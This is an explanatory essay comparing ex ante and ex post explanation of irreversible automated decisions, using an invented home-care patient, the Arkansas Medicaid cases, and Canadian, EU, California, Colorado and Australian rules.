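# Ex ante versus ex post disclosure for irreversible automated decisions

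## When an automated decision can be explained

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software produces, either with no human involvement or with a human who relies heavily on the output. Banks use such decisions to grant or refuse credit, employers to sort job applications, and public agencies to set benefits. The operator can tell the person how the software works, or why it produced their result, either before the decision takes effect (ex ante disclosure) or afterwards (ex post disclosure). A decision takes effect when it changes the person's situation, for example when payments stop, an account closes or a nurse no longer visits. That can happen weeks after the software produces its output.

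The timing of an explanation matters much more when a decision's effect is irreversible, meaning that no later correction or payment can fully undo it, than when someone can easily put a mistake right later. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) observe in *Two Means to an End Goal* that many policy texts provide for explanations of AI decisions without specifying whether they should come before or after the decision, or whether they should cover the whole system or the single case.

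### One patient's home care

Nora Finch, an invented patient, is 78 and needs help bathing and dressing. Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with little money, pays for an aide to spend 30 hours a week with her. Then the state agency that runs the programme concludes from a formula that she no longer qualifies.

Her case is modeled on Arkansas. According to the United States Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit in *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022), a state nurse used professional discretion to decide who qualified until 2016, when the state switched to an algorithm and almost half of the beneficiaries lost some of their services. In 2019, the state introduced a newer tool, in which a contractor's nurse visits patients and asks them questions, and software sorts them into eligibility tiers based on their answers.

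| Date | What happens to Finch | What the agency could tell her from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | Rules set: the agency adopts the questions, the formula and the cut-off | How the system works in general |
| 4 February | Data collected: a nurse visits and records her answers | Which facts about her will go into the formula |
| 5 February | Score computed: she falls below the cut-off | Her score and what produced it |
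| 1 March | Decision proposed: the agency intends to end her care | The intended outcome, its date and the reasons |
| 15 March | Decision in effect: the aide stops coming | The final outcome, with a reply to any objection |
| 30 May | Appeal deadline passed | The same facts, with no appeal left to use them in |

In a general notice, an agency states that it will use an automated system and explains how the system works, before it has made any decision about the person. Finch might get one with her enrolment papers or from the nurse at the door. It can list the questions, the weight of each answer, the cut-off and what happens to people who fall below it. It cannot include her score, because nobody has computed it yet. But people who learn of a method early can object before the agency applies it to anyone. The Associated Press (2018) reported that a judge ordered Arkansas in 2018 to stop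 using its 2016 formula because the state had not given adequate public notice before using it to allocate hours of help to about 8,000 people. The state owed that notice to the public, not to each patient, but the failure still occurred when the agency set its rules, and no letter about one patient's hours could have repaired it.

In a notice of a proposed decision, the agency tells a person what it intends to decide in their case, and why, before the decision takes effect. The hold period is the time between the notice and the decision taking effect, which in Finch's case runs from 1 to 15 March. By 1 March the agency knows her answers, her score and the cut-off she missed, so the letter can include all three. The federal Medicaid regulations, in the eCFR's *Fair Hearings for Applicants and Beneficiaries*, require such a notice to include the intended action and its date, the specific reasons,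 the regulations that support the action and the right to a hearing. The letter cannot include the final outcome, because Finch may reply that the nurse assessed her on a good day, when she could button her cardigan, and the agency may change its mind.

A notice can arrive on time without explaining the decision. Another Arkansas patient, Jacquelyn Dearmore, alleged that the notice she got in November 2019 gave no specific reasons and did not identify a reduction, though the plan that came with it cut her care from 143 hours a month to 103. The United States District Court, Eastern District of Arkansas, let her claim go forward in *Elder v. Putnam* (2021). Medicare, the federal insurance mainly for older people, separates notice from explanation by design. Under the *Notice Instructions for the Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage (NOMNC)* from CMS, the federal agency for both programmes, a provider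 must tell a home-care patient at least two days ahead which kind of service will end and when, on a form with no field for individual reasons. The patient-specific facts and detailed reasons go on a second form, which CMS's *Notice Instructions for the Detailed Explanation of Non-Coverage (DENC)* require only once the patient has appealed, so she must decide whether to appeal before she has the reasons in writing.

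Reasons sent with the decision would reach Finch on 15 March, the day the aide stops coming. They can include everything that the letter of 1 March could, plus the agency's answer to any objection. If nobody warned her, this is also when she first learns of the decision. She can still appeal, but her care will already have stopped when she does.

An explanation given on request after the decision can be the fullest kind, because Finch can ask about the particular thing she doubts, but its use to her depends on when she gets it. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box (2017)* lists three aims for an explanation: to help the person understand the decision, to provide grounds for contesting it, and to show what could change to get a better result in future. All three are open to her in April, but by June the appeal deadline has passed and grounds for contesting are of little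 use. That leaves understanding and recourse, which is researchers' term for the things a person can change about themselves to get a better decision next time. Recourse has little to offer Finch, because the surest way for her to get back to 30 hours is for her condition to get worse.

Contestability, the extent to which a person can effectively challenge a decision and have it changed, can therefore fall over time even as more information becomes available. A successful challenge may not restore what the person lost in the meantime. Ginger Elder, the first plaintiff in the Arkansas suit, had been receiving about 30 hours of care a week. According to her complaint, as the United States District Court, Eastern District of Arkansas, summarised it, the state assessed her around 15 January 2019, issued its notice on 15 March and ended her care on 25 March, although it had already received her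 appeal. The care did not resume until 26 May. She maintained that resuming it did not make up for the care and medical treatment she had missed. The state conceded that it had cut the plaintiffs' benefits despite their requests to continue them, and attributed this to a mistake. It later agreed to pay $460,000 to settle the case, as Legal Aid of Arkansas reported in *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

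### Before or after, system or case

The standard vocabulary for these differences comes from *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017), an article about the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The article classifies explanations by content and timing. An explanation of system functionality covers the system's general logic, criteria and foreseeable consequences, while an explanation of a specific decision covers the reasons and individual circumstances behind one result. An explanation is ex ante if it comes before the automated decision-making and ex post if it comes after.

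The two distinctions give four combinations, but Wachter and colleagues argue that one of them, an ex ante explanation of a specific decision, is impossible. An ex ante explanation "can logically address only system functionality", they write, because nobody can know the rationale for a decision before it is made. In their example, a credit score provider can describe beforehand the types of data it considers, the purpose of the score and its likely influence on interest rates. Afterwards it can also tell the applicant her score, which of her data it used and how much weight each item had. They infer that the notices the GDPR requires when data is collected can cover only the system, and they call this difficulty the "timeline problem". Whether the GDPR grants a right to explanation at all is a separate dispute.

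Regulators work with a similar pair of categories. The UK's data protection authority, in the ICO's *Explaining decisions made with AI*, separates process-based explanations, about how an organisation governs its system, from outcome-based ones, about what happened in a particular decision. (The ICO has the guidance under review following the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.)

Whether the fourth combination is empty depends on which event counts as the decision. *In Terms of Explainability (2026)* assigns a time *t<sub>E</sub>* to an explanation and a time *t<sub>X</sub>* to the thing it explains, and the explanation comes beforehand if *t<sub>E</sub>* < *t<sub>X</sub>*. For an automated decision, *X* could be either the output or the effect.

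Some automated decisions take effect the moment they are made. When a bank's fraud filter blocks a card payment, for example, the shopper at the till is immediately unable to complete her purchase. Wachter and colleagues are right that in such cases nobody can explain the particular refusal in advance, and that anything the bank tells its customers beforehand has to be general.

In Finch's case, the software produced its output on 5 February, and the decision took effect on 15 March. A letter of 1 March is ex post under Wachter and colleagues' definition, because the software has already run, but it is ex ante relative to the effect. It can also be as specific as any explanation she receives later. Their claim therefore holds for outputs, but not for what a person can learn before her situation changes. Long gaps also occur in practice. Almost ten weeks passed between Elder's assessment and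 the end of her care, though she had formal notice for only the last ten days. The people who design the procedure decide how long an output waits before taking effect, and often whether it waits at all.

Courts also have to choose which event counts as the decision. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that computes credit scores for others to use. According to a case note, *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, the court held that computing the score is itself an automated decision where a third party that receives it "draws strongly" on it. In such cases, the decision happens when the score is computed. An applicant who learned the grounds for her score at that point would legally be getting an explanation after the decision, but before any lender had turned her down.

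Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017), also noticed this gap, in which an operator can process the data and reveal the result without yet issuing an "ultimate decision". Their main objection does not depend on the gap. If *f* is the model and *x* is a person's data, the result is *f(x)*. A trained model is generally deterministic, so the same data always yield the same result unless someone changes the model. Anyone who has *x* and a complete account of *f* can therefore work out *f(x)*, and see what drives it, before the operator runs the model. Selbst and Powles reject the idea of "case-specific decision rules", which Wachter and colleagues list under specific decisions, because one set of rules decides every case.

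Suppose Finch's agency publishes its whole formula: three points for needing help with bathing, three with dressing, two with eating, two for memory loss, and care for anyone who scores at least five. Finch needs help with bathing and dressing. In January she can work out that she scores six, and that she would not qualify without the points for dressing, because she would have only three. The general notice alone therefore gives her an explanation of her own case. Wachter and colleagues concede that this is possible for simple or linear models that the operator fully discloses.

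She cannot know *x* in January, because the formula uses what the nurse records on 4 February. If the nurse writes that Finch dresses herself, the kitchen-table sum will have used the wrong data, even though the arithmetic was correct. Selbst and Powles's objection is therefore logically sound, but it shows only that a specific explanation is possible once both the rules and the recorded data exist, and no earlier. Such an explanation also requires the complete model. They admit that trade secrecy could prevent access to it, and that many machine-learning systems are hard to explain at both levels. A notice that lists the model's features without enough information about their weights would let a person check for some errors but do little else.

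They allow one exception, a model with a randomised output, which they considered atypical in 2017. Such models are less unusual now, since chatbots commonly sample their answers and can respond differently to the same question. Even someone with full knowledge of *f* and *x* cannot be certain of such a system's output in advance. But once the system has produced an output, the operator can still disclose it during a hold period before acting on it.

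A full account of the system, together with the data, explains the case, but an explanation of the case may reveal very little about the system. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative? (2025)* examines how much a user learns about the system's decision function, *f*, from the explanation of a single result. It finds that common explanation methods are uninformative when the user can assume little or nothing about *f*, but become informative if the user can assume that *f* is simple or robust, for instance a shallow decision tree. A patient who learns that dressing was the reason she lost her care has not learned how a complicated formula treats anyone else, so a specific explanation cannot replace a general notice.

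The Arkansas litigation shows that information about the system differs from information about the individual case, and that the two need to be joined. Ethel Jacobs, a patient who sued over the 2016 formula, lost her claims about ascertainable standards in *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016) but won her claims about notice. According to the United States Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, the court then ordered notices that explain a reduction with specific references to the methodology and are as specific as practicable about the patient's health.

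Computer scientists often use "post-hoc" to describe how an explanation is produced, not when it is given. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis (2026)*, a post-hoc rationalisation comes from a separate module, or from a system that observes the decision-making from outside, while an introspective explanation draws on the process that produced the decision. Finch could therefore receive a post-hoc rationalisation on 1 March, well before her care ends, and an introspective explanation in June. The distinction affects whether she can trust the reasons, since a post-hoc rationalisation may have little to do with what the software did.

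### Human review, consent and audit

Human review differs from disclosure because it puts someone in a position to change the result, rather than only informing the person affected. Draft guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, quoted by Selbst and Powles, require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. Article 22(3) of the GDPR lists human intervention, a chance to express one's view and a right to contest the decision, but, as Wachter and colleagues stress, not an explanation. Recital 71, in the law's non-binding preamble, adds an explanation to the list. In practice, disclosure and review can each happen without the other. A supervisor might recheck Finch's score on 20 February without Finch ever knowing, or Finch might get a letter that explains the result very well when nobody in the office has the power to change it.

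Explicit consent is permission, and the GDPR accepts it as one ground for a solely automated decision. The safeguards of Article 22(3) still apply to a person who has given it. Finch may sign a form on 4 February without learning anything about the formula, and reading a full account of the formula would not mean that she agreed to it. Because she depends on the aide, she can hardly refuse to sign, so her signature is poor evidence of what she understood.

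Audits examine how a system performs across many people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI (2026)* notes that New York City's Local Law 144 requires both bias audits and notice for automated hiring tools. An employer cannot meet one requirement by satisfying the other. When Schmude and colleagues asked 14 experts to sort 40 cards of explanation and contestation mechanisms into groups of their own, "auditing" was one of the contestation groups, alongside appeals and judicial remedies. The sample was small and recruited partly through the researchers' own networks, but the grouping makes sense because regulators and campaigners can use an audit to challenge a system. But an auditor might find that the home-care formula treats men and women alike and predicts need well on average, and still not notice that a nurse ticked the wrong box for the question about dressing.

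## Which decisions cannot be undone

A later remedy "fully" undoes an effect only if it puts the person in the situation she would have been in had the operator decided the other way from the start. Restoring what she had before is not enough. If Finch's agency ends her care in March and restores it in June, she again has 30 hours a week, as she did in February, but she has missed the help she would have had in April and May under the opposite decision.

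Let *L(t)* be the loss that remains after the best correction and payment the person can actually obtain at time *t*. The effect is reversible at *t* if *L(t)* = 0 and irreversible if *L(t)* > 0, and the larger *L(t)* is, the more irreversible the effect. A remedy that exists in principle but nobody will provide does not reduce *L(t)*.

### Revoking a decision and repairing its effect

An operator may be able to revoke a decision without undoing its consequences. Arkansas restored Ginger Elder's care, but only after she had gone without roughly 265 hours of help, which later visits could not replace.

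Some decisions cannot be revoked even though most of the harm can be repaired. Suppose a city's software wrongly marks a parked car as abandoned, and the city auctions it to a buyer who is entitled to keep it. Nobody can revoke the sale, but if the city compensates the owner, he can buy a car of the same model and age and will have lost little except a few afternoons. Procedural rules can also make a decision final when its effect could still change. Finch's right to appeal expires on 30 May, although the agency could still send the aide back the next morning.

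Money fully repairs some losses, such as a $40 overcharge that the bank returns with interest. It cannot repair a broken hip or a missed funeral, though a court may award a sum for either. Money repairs many other losses only if it arrives in time. For example, someone who receives a week's wages two months late may already have lost their flat because they couldn't pay the rent.

### Effects that become permanent later

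Some effects become permanent on a fixed date. A photo service that closes an account might keep the files for 30 days and then erase them, so *L(t)* stays near zero for a month and then jumps. Other effects build up gradually, as when a patient loses strength with each week that nobody helps her out of bed. A small loss can also set off a larger one, as in the rent example.

If a decision's effect becomes permanent on date *T*, and a person needs *d* days to understand the reasons, collect evidence and get an answer, an explanation must reach her by *T* − *d* to be useful. A customer of the photo service who needs 12 days must have the reasons by day 18. By then the decision has already taken effect, because she has been locked out since the first day, but the reasons can still save her photos. Ex post disclosure is too late only when the loss becomes permanent faster than a person can contest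 the decision. For Finch, who may fall in the bath on the first morning without an aide, *T* could be 15 March itself.

### What waiting is worth

Economists have a separate argument for caution with irreversible choices. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974), analysed choices such as whether to develop wild land before anyone knows how much its preservation is worth. The owner can put off building until next year, but cannot restore the wilderness after building. If better information may arrive in the meantime, waiting has a value that a comparison of average outcomes leaves out, because it keeps both choices open. This option value (Arrow and Fisher called it "quasi-option value") exists even for someone who is indifferent to risk.

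Suppose Finch's care costs $3,000 a month, the agency looks two months ahead, and one score in five is wrong. If her score is right, she does not need the aide. If it is wrong, she will fall soon after the care ends, an irreversible harm that the agency values at $20,000. The agency can delay its decision for a month, during which her reply will show whether the score was right.

| What the agency does | Score right (80%) | Score wrong (20%) | Expected value |
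|---|---|---|---|
| Ends care now | +$6,000 | $6,000 − $20,000 = −$14,000 | +$2,000 |
| Keeps care for both months | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Holds for a month, then decides on her reply | +$3,000 | $0 | +$2,400 |

Holding is better by $400 because the agency never causes the fall, even though it pays for a month of unnecessary care in four cases out of five. A manager who compares only the first two rows will miss this and end the care now.

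The result changes if the effect is reversible. Suppose the agency could fully repair a mistake by restoring care in the second month and paying Finch the $3,000 it saved in the first month. Ending care at once would then be worth $4,800, twice as much as holding.

The result also changes if the month brings little information. If only half of the wrongly scored patients manage to show the mistake in time, and the agency ends care for everyone else in the second month, the value of holding falls to $700, well below that of acting at once. With these numbers, almost nine in ten would have to succeed for holding to be worth as much as acting at once. A letter that gives a patient a month but no reasons therefore probably brings most of the cost of waiting and little of the benefit.

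Finch and the $20,000 figure are both invented, and if the figure were below $18,000, acting at once would be better. Comparing real delays with real harms requires evidence. The argument also depends on new information arriving while the operator waits. A lender that refuses an applicant never learns whether she would have repaid, however long it waits, because it could find out only by lending to her.

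### Irreparable harm in court

Judges face a similar choice when someone asks for an interim order, which freezes a situation until the court decides the case. In the United States, under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the applicant must show that she is likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours her, and that the order serves the public interest. English courts, following *American Cyanamid v Ethicon* (1975), ask whether damages would be an adequate remedy. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *RJR-MacDonald v Canada* (1994) that "irreparable" describes the kind of harm, not its size. The court included harm that money cannot measure and harm for which one party cannot collect damages from the other.

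Like the definition above, these tests ask whether a later remedy would be good enough. But courts are often optimistic that later payment will be. In *Sampson v. Murray* (1974), the US Supreme Court held that a dismissed federal employee's temporary loss of income fell short of irreparable injury, though it left room for extraordinary cases. Back pay would replace her wages, but not necessarily the other things someone without savings could lose while waiting for it.

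Sometimes a claimant will not be paid at all. In *Edelman v. Jordan* (1974), the same court held that federal courts generally cannot order a state to pay past welfare benefits that it wrongly withheld. For such a claimant, even a purely financial loss can be irreversible, and the Canadian test recognises this more readily than a test based only on whether money could in theory make up the loss.

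An interim order also has to come before the harm it is meant to prevent. Finch can't ask for one without knowing what the agency intends to do, or show that she is likely to win without knowing why. If she hears nothing until the aide stops coming, a judge can only shorten the harm.

### How rules grade reversibility

Canada's federal government grades automated systems partly by how reversible their effects are. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to assess a system's impact before using it, and its April 2023 version set duties for each of four impact levels.

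| Level | Typical effects | General notice | Explanation | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | "reversible and brief" | None | Published, for common results | Software may decide alone |
| II | "likely reversible and short-term" | Plain-language notice in every service channel | To the client, with any denial or regulatory action | Software may decide alone |
| III | "difficult to reverse" and "ongoing" | As at Level II, plus published documentation about the system | As at Level II | A human decides |
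| IV | "irreversible and perpetual" | As at Level III | As at Level II | A human decides |

The explanation duty is the same from Level II to Level IV. At every level, the directive places notices under "before decisions" and explanations under "after decisions." A person who faces an irreversible decision gets a human decision-maker and a system that the Treasury Board has approved, but she does not get an explanation of her case any earlier. Other law may give her a right to one, because the directive's duties add to other legal requirements. The directive also describes procedural fairness, the principle that governs official decisions in Canada, as demanding more when a decision is more significant.

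In November 2024, the Government of Canada circulated a draft revision, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), that would have extended plain-language notice to Level I. A department that denied a benefit or service would have had to tell the client the principal factors behind the output, such as scores or weights, and how officers had used that output. The draft also required recourse options that are "timely, effective, and easy to access", but kept explanations under "after decisions".

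The *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, determines a system's level. It has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. The area on impact, which covers reversibility and duration along with rights, health and economic interests, accounts for 52 of those points. Level IV starts at 76 per cent, or about 129 points. A system that scored the maximum for impact and nothing elsewhere would get 31 per cent, which is Level II, where software may decide alone. No real system would score nothing elsewhere, but an irreversible effect does not by itself put a system in the top level. The tool's page of May 2026 cites the duties on legal advice and gender-based analysis under section numbers that both the 2023 text and the draft give to other duties, so the directive has evidently changed again.

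Safeguards can also lower the level. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the points for mitigation deducts 15 per cent from its risk score, so a system with 140 points (Level IV) would drop to 119 (Level III). Good safeguards may justify a discount by making mistakes rarer, but they do not make the remaining mistakes any less permanent. In 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat still described reversibility and expected duration as the criteria that distinguish the levels. On the 2026 page, the levels "also vary" with these factors, and with the context and the risk of the data.

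Under the older rules, a system that manages the employment insurance workload by giving priority to active claims scored 30 points, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. That put it in Level I, which required no notice. The same rules required Public Services and Procurement Canada to post a plain-language notice for an assistant that handles pay cases, and to explain any denial to the client. Sorting a queue is usually harmless, but a claimant without wages can suffer a permanent loss in the weeks before an officer opens her file.

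Some irreversible decisions are not graded at all. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that only assist an officer, but it excludes software that applies a clear legal rule without judgment, such as a minimum age of 18. Such software can do as much lasting damage as a complicated model if the file contains the wrong date of birth.

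The EU uses reversibility for a different purpose, to help decide which kinds of AI system its 2024 AI Act should regulate most strictly. The Act's *Article 7* lets the European Commission add uses to the list of high-risk systems, the rules for which apply from 2 December 2027. Under Article 7(2)(i), in the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the Commission must consider, among other things, how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome, given the technical solutions available. It may not treat an outcome that harms people's health, safety or fundamental rights as "easily corrigible or reversible".

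Under that last clause, reversibility depends on the type of harm, whereas under the definition above it depends on whether the decision can in fact be undone. If a platform wrongly removes a political post and restores it an hour later, the removal may still have affected freedom of expression, and if so, the Commission must treat it as not easily reversible. The rule will sometimes overstate the harm, but it prevents a company from arguing that a rights violation hardly matters because an engineer could reverse the setting.

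Article 7(2) also treats damages differently from the courts. Another of its criteria is whether existing EU law already offers effective redress, expressly excluding claims for damages, whereas a judge may refuse an interim order because damages will be available later. But the article guides the Commission in drawing up a list of systems, and does not require the operator of a listed system to explain an irreversible decision any earlier than a reversible one.

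### Hard cases

A couple apply for a mortgage on a particular home. On Monday, the bank's software refuses them because it has wrongly matched one of them to a debtor of the same name, and on Thursday the seller accepts another offer. The bank can still approve the loan on Friday, but the home is gone. How much the couple have lost depends on what else is for sale. A small payment might make up the difference if the home was one of many identical new flats, but not if it was the only one nearby with a ground-floor bedroom for an elderly parent. The effect of the refusal was fully reversible until Thursday, so reasons given on Monday, after the refusal, would have come early enough. A hold period would not have helped, because the couple would still have had no loan while it ran.

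Suppose a delivery platform suspends a driver for a week over suspected fraud, then clears him and pays him the $900 he would have earned. (Drivers have challenged permanent removals over suspected fraud in the Uber litigation in Amsterdam.) A driver with savings has lost almost nothing. Another has $700 in the bank and $1,400 in rent due on Friday, and by the time the payment arrives, his landlord has filed for eviction. The platform made and corrected the same decision in both cases, so it cannot tell from the type of decision whether the effect is reversible. It could ask the driver how a suspension would affect him before imposing one, or pay him during the investigation, which would keep *L(t)* close to zero for both drivers.

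The US Supreme Court held in *Nken v. Holder* (2009) that deportation is not categorically irreparable, because people who win their cases after removal can return with the government's help. In 2012, the government told the court that its process for bringing people back had not been as consistently effective as it had implied in its brief. This is a good reason to define *L(t)* by the remedy a person can actually obtain. Even a reliable process would help only people who are still alive and free to travel, and someone sent back to a country where they were persecuted may not be.

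The operator largely decides how reversible an account deletion is. It can restore the files if it locks the account and keeps a copy, but not if it erases everything at once. Storage for a month usually costs little, so operators rarely have a good reason to erase the data immediately unless the law or the user requires it. Restoring the files does not repair everything, though. A shop that sells Christmas decorations through its account and regains access on 27 December recovers its photographs and customers' addresses, but not the sales it missed before Christmas.

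Organ allocation is a harder case. Once a surgeon has transplanted a kidney, nobody can take it back and give it to another patient whom the software wrongly ranked lower. That second patient has lost a chance. She may get another kidney next month and do just as well, or she may die on the list, and nobody knows which on the day of the decision. The effect is about as irreversible as any, but a long hold would be a mistake, because a donated organ lasts only hours outside the body and the first patient needs it too. Arrow and Fisher's argument assumes that waiting leaves the choice open, but here waiting can destroy the organ. Any explanation that could change the result therefore has to come before there is an organ to allocate.

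### Refusing a benefit and taking one away

Suppose Finch has a neighbour with the same needs who has never had an aide, and the formula wrongly rejects his application. Compared with how each would have fared under the opposite decision, he loses as much as she does. He goes unwashed for as many weeks, he is as likely to fall, and no later payment will give him those weeks back. If irreversibility were all that mattered, both would have the same claim to an early explanation.

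There are still reasons to treat the two cases differently. Finch has arranged her life around the aide. Her daughter may have taken a job in another city because someone was coming every morning, and could not easily reverse that move in the fortnight before the care ends. The agency also once found that Finch qualified, while it has no earlier finding about the neighbour. If her condition has not improved, a sudden failure to qualify suggests a mistake, or a change in the rules that the agency ought to explain.

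These reasons are weaker as a general rule than they look. Some people lose benefits they hardly used, and some applicants have already given up a lease or a job because they reasonably expected to be approved. The effect of a hold period is a more dependable difference. While the agency holds its decision, Finch keeps her aide, but the neighbour goes on without one. Notice of a proposed refusal would let him correct the nurse's form, but each day of waiting would add to his loss. To protect him as well as it protects Finch, the agency would have to send an aide while it checked his score, and bear the cost if the score turned out to be right. Otherwise, it could give him its reasons on the day it refused him and review the case within the week.

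## General notices given before any decision

Finch's neighbour would go without an aide during a hold period, so he needs any information that could protect him before the agency assesses him. Before the assessment, he can get only a general notice. Australia will require such notices from 10 December 2026, and California and Colorado from 1 January 2027. The GDPR (Articles 13 and 14) and the EU AI Act (Article 26(11)) impose related duties.

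### California's notice and opt-out

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) govern businesses that use "automated decisionmaking technology" to provide or deny someone financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare. The rules don't cover government bodies or an agency like Finch's. Many small firms are also exempt because, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), the rules exclude any business that meets none of three thresholds: about $28 million in annual revenue, personal data on 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing data.

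The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules cover software only if a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a human reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules therefore still apply if a manager approves every recommendation unread, but the business owes the applicant no notice if her review meets these requirements. The agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) had a wider definition, which also covered software that substantially facilitates a human's decision.

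Suppose a large landlord in Sacramento lets software alone choose between applicants for an apartment. The landlord must give each applicant a "Pre-use Notice" no later than when it collects the data the software will process. The notice must be prominent and state the specific purpose, in this case choosing a tenant. It must also explain how the software processes personal data, which categories of data affect the output, what kind of output the software produces, and how the landlord will use it. Finally, it must tell applicants how to opt out, what would happen if they did, and how to ask for more information later.

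The landlord need not disclose any weights or a cut-off. The California Privacy Protection Agency explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it reduced the "granularity" of the required information to make the rules simpler for businesses to implement. The landlord may also leave out trade secrets and anything that would weaken its defences against fraud. An applicant might therefore learn that her rental history affects her score, but not that one late payment is enough to bring it below the cut-off, so she could not do the calculation that Finch did.

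If she opts out before the landlord starts processing her data, the landlord must not use the software on her. If she opts out later, the landlord has up to 15 business days to stop, and the rule does not require it to reopen a decision it has already made.

The landlord does not have to offer an opt-out if it lets applicants appeal to a human who has the authority to overturn the decision. It must answer an appeal within 45 days, or 90 if it explains the delay, and it need not keep the flat empty in the meantime. A business can choose to offer the appeal even when the harm would be irreversible, although an appeal comes after the harm and an opt-out can prevent it. An employer can still promote someone who wins an appeal on day 40, but the landlord will have let the flat by then.

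A business need not offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the software only to assess how well an applicant for a job or course would perform, or only to allocate employees' work or pay. The software must work for that purpose and must not unlawfully discriminate. An earlier draft also required the business to evaluate the software and put policies and training in place, but the California Privacy Protection Agency dropped those conditions. It also dropped an exception for security and fraud prevention, partly because a business can rely on the human appeal instead. A delivery platform that uses software alone to suspend a driver over suspected fraud must therefore offer the driver an opt-out or an appeal, even if the driver is self-employed.

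After the decision, the business has to explain it only to someone who asks. The explanation must enable her to understand how the software processed her data to produce its output, and must describe how the business used that output. The business again has 45 days to answer, or 90 with an extension. Someone who wants to read the explanation before she writes her appeal could therefore wait a total of 90 days for answers to her request and her appeal, or 180 with extensions.

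### Colorado and Australia

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, and that a court challenge by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay it.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers many decisions that California's rules do not. It applies whenever software "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, so the operator still has duties even when a person carefully reviews the output. It also covers insurance and public benefits, and applies to businesses of any size.

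But it has large exemptions. It excludes fraud prevention, and it covers only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, so the self-employed driver would have no rights under it. Most of its duties do not apply to "covered entities" under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, except when they act as employers. HIPAA counts Medicaid as a health plan, so if Finch lived in Colorado, the agency would probably owe her only a general notice that it uses advanced technologies, which it could include with other papers about patients' rights. (She would keep her federal right to a notice before her care ends.)

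Where the law applies, the notice before use can be very short. The operator must state that it uses or will use such software and how people can find out more. A prominent public posting or link near the point of interaction is enough. Colorado gives no right to opt out. Most of the information comes within 30 days after an adverse decision, when the operator must describe the decision and the software's role in it, and explain how to request details such as the categories and sources of the data. The person can then ask for instructions on correcting wrong data, and for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The operator need not correct opinions, predictions or scores. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 must usually give an operator 60 days to fix a violation before taking action.

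The later disclosure may soon become more useful. The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) proposed detailed rules in August, and the law requires it to adopt final ones by 1 January 2027. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026), an employer would have to give the specific principal reasons for the outcome and describe the role of any human reviewers. The law firm concludes that employers could not use a tool if its vendor was unable to supply those reasons. The deadline would still be 30 days after the decision.

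Australia's new duty concerns only what an organisation publishes in its privacy policy, according to the *ADM Issues Paper* (2026) from the OAIC, the country's privacy regulator. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* explains that the duty applies when a computer program uses personal information about an individual to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it, and the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect that person's rights or interests. A spreadsheet with automated formulas can count as such a program. The policy must list the kinds of personal information and decisions involved, but generally doesn't have to explain exactly how the program works. The reform creates no general right to human review.

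| | California | Colorado | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| If a human makes the final decision | Outside the rules if the human meets the test for involvement | Covered if the output materially influences the decision | Covered if the program's part is substantially and directly related to the decision |
| Notice before use | Prominent notice, by the time of data collection | Public posting is enough | Privacy policy |
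| Main content | Purpose, categories of data, type and use of output, rights | Use of the software and how to find out more | Kinds of data and decisions |
| Way to avoid the software | Opt-out, with exceptions | None | None |
| After an adverse decision | Explanation on request, in 45 to 90 days | Disclosure within 30 days, then correction and review on request | Nothing under this duty |

### What people can do with a notice

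The case for general notice is that people who know what to expect can opt out, correct their data or go elsewhere before any harm occurs.

Of the three laws, only California's provides for an opt-out. The business must describe the alternative process but need not give the error rate of that process or the automated one, so an applicant has to guess whether opting out would help her. A clerk who reads applications by hand may be slower than the software and no more accurate.

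A person has to see her data to correct them. The Sacramento notice might list eviction records as a category, but it would not show her that the landlord's file wrongly includes her cousin's eviction. Californians can ask a business what data it holds about them and have it correct mistakes, but the business has 45 days to respond to each request. That may be soon enough for an employee whose employer scores her every quarter, but it is much too slow for someone applying for a flat that will be taken within days. Other errors, such as a wrong tick on the nurse's form, are made only after the notice arrives.

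People can go elsewhere only if they have an alternative. Finch has only one Medicaid programme. A job applicant can try many employers, but several may use the same screening software, and even different systems can fail the same people. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), by Connor Toups, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, compared commercial systems for text, images and speech on 11 datasets. It found that every available system failed on some of the same inputs, and that this happened more often than if their errors were independent. Those systems did not screen job applicants, so the problem could be smaller or larger in hiring.

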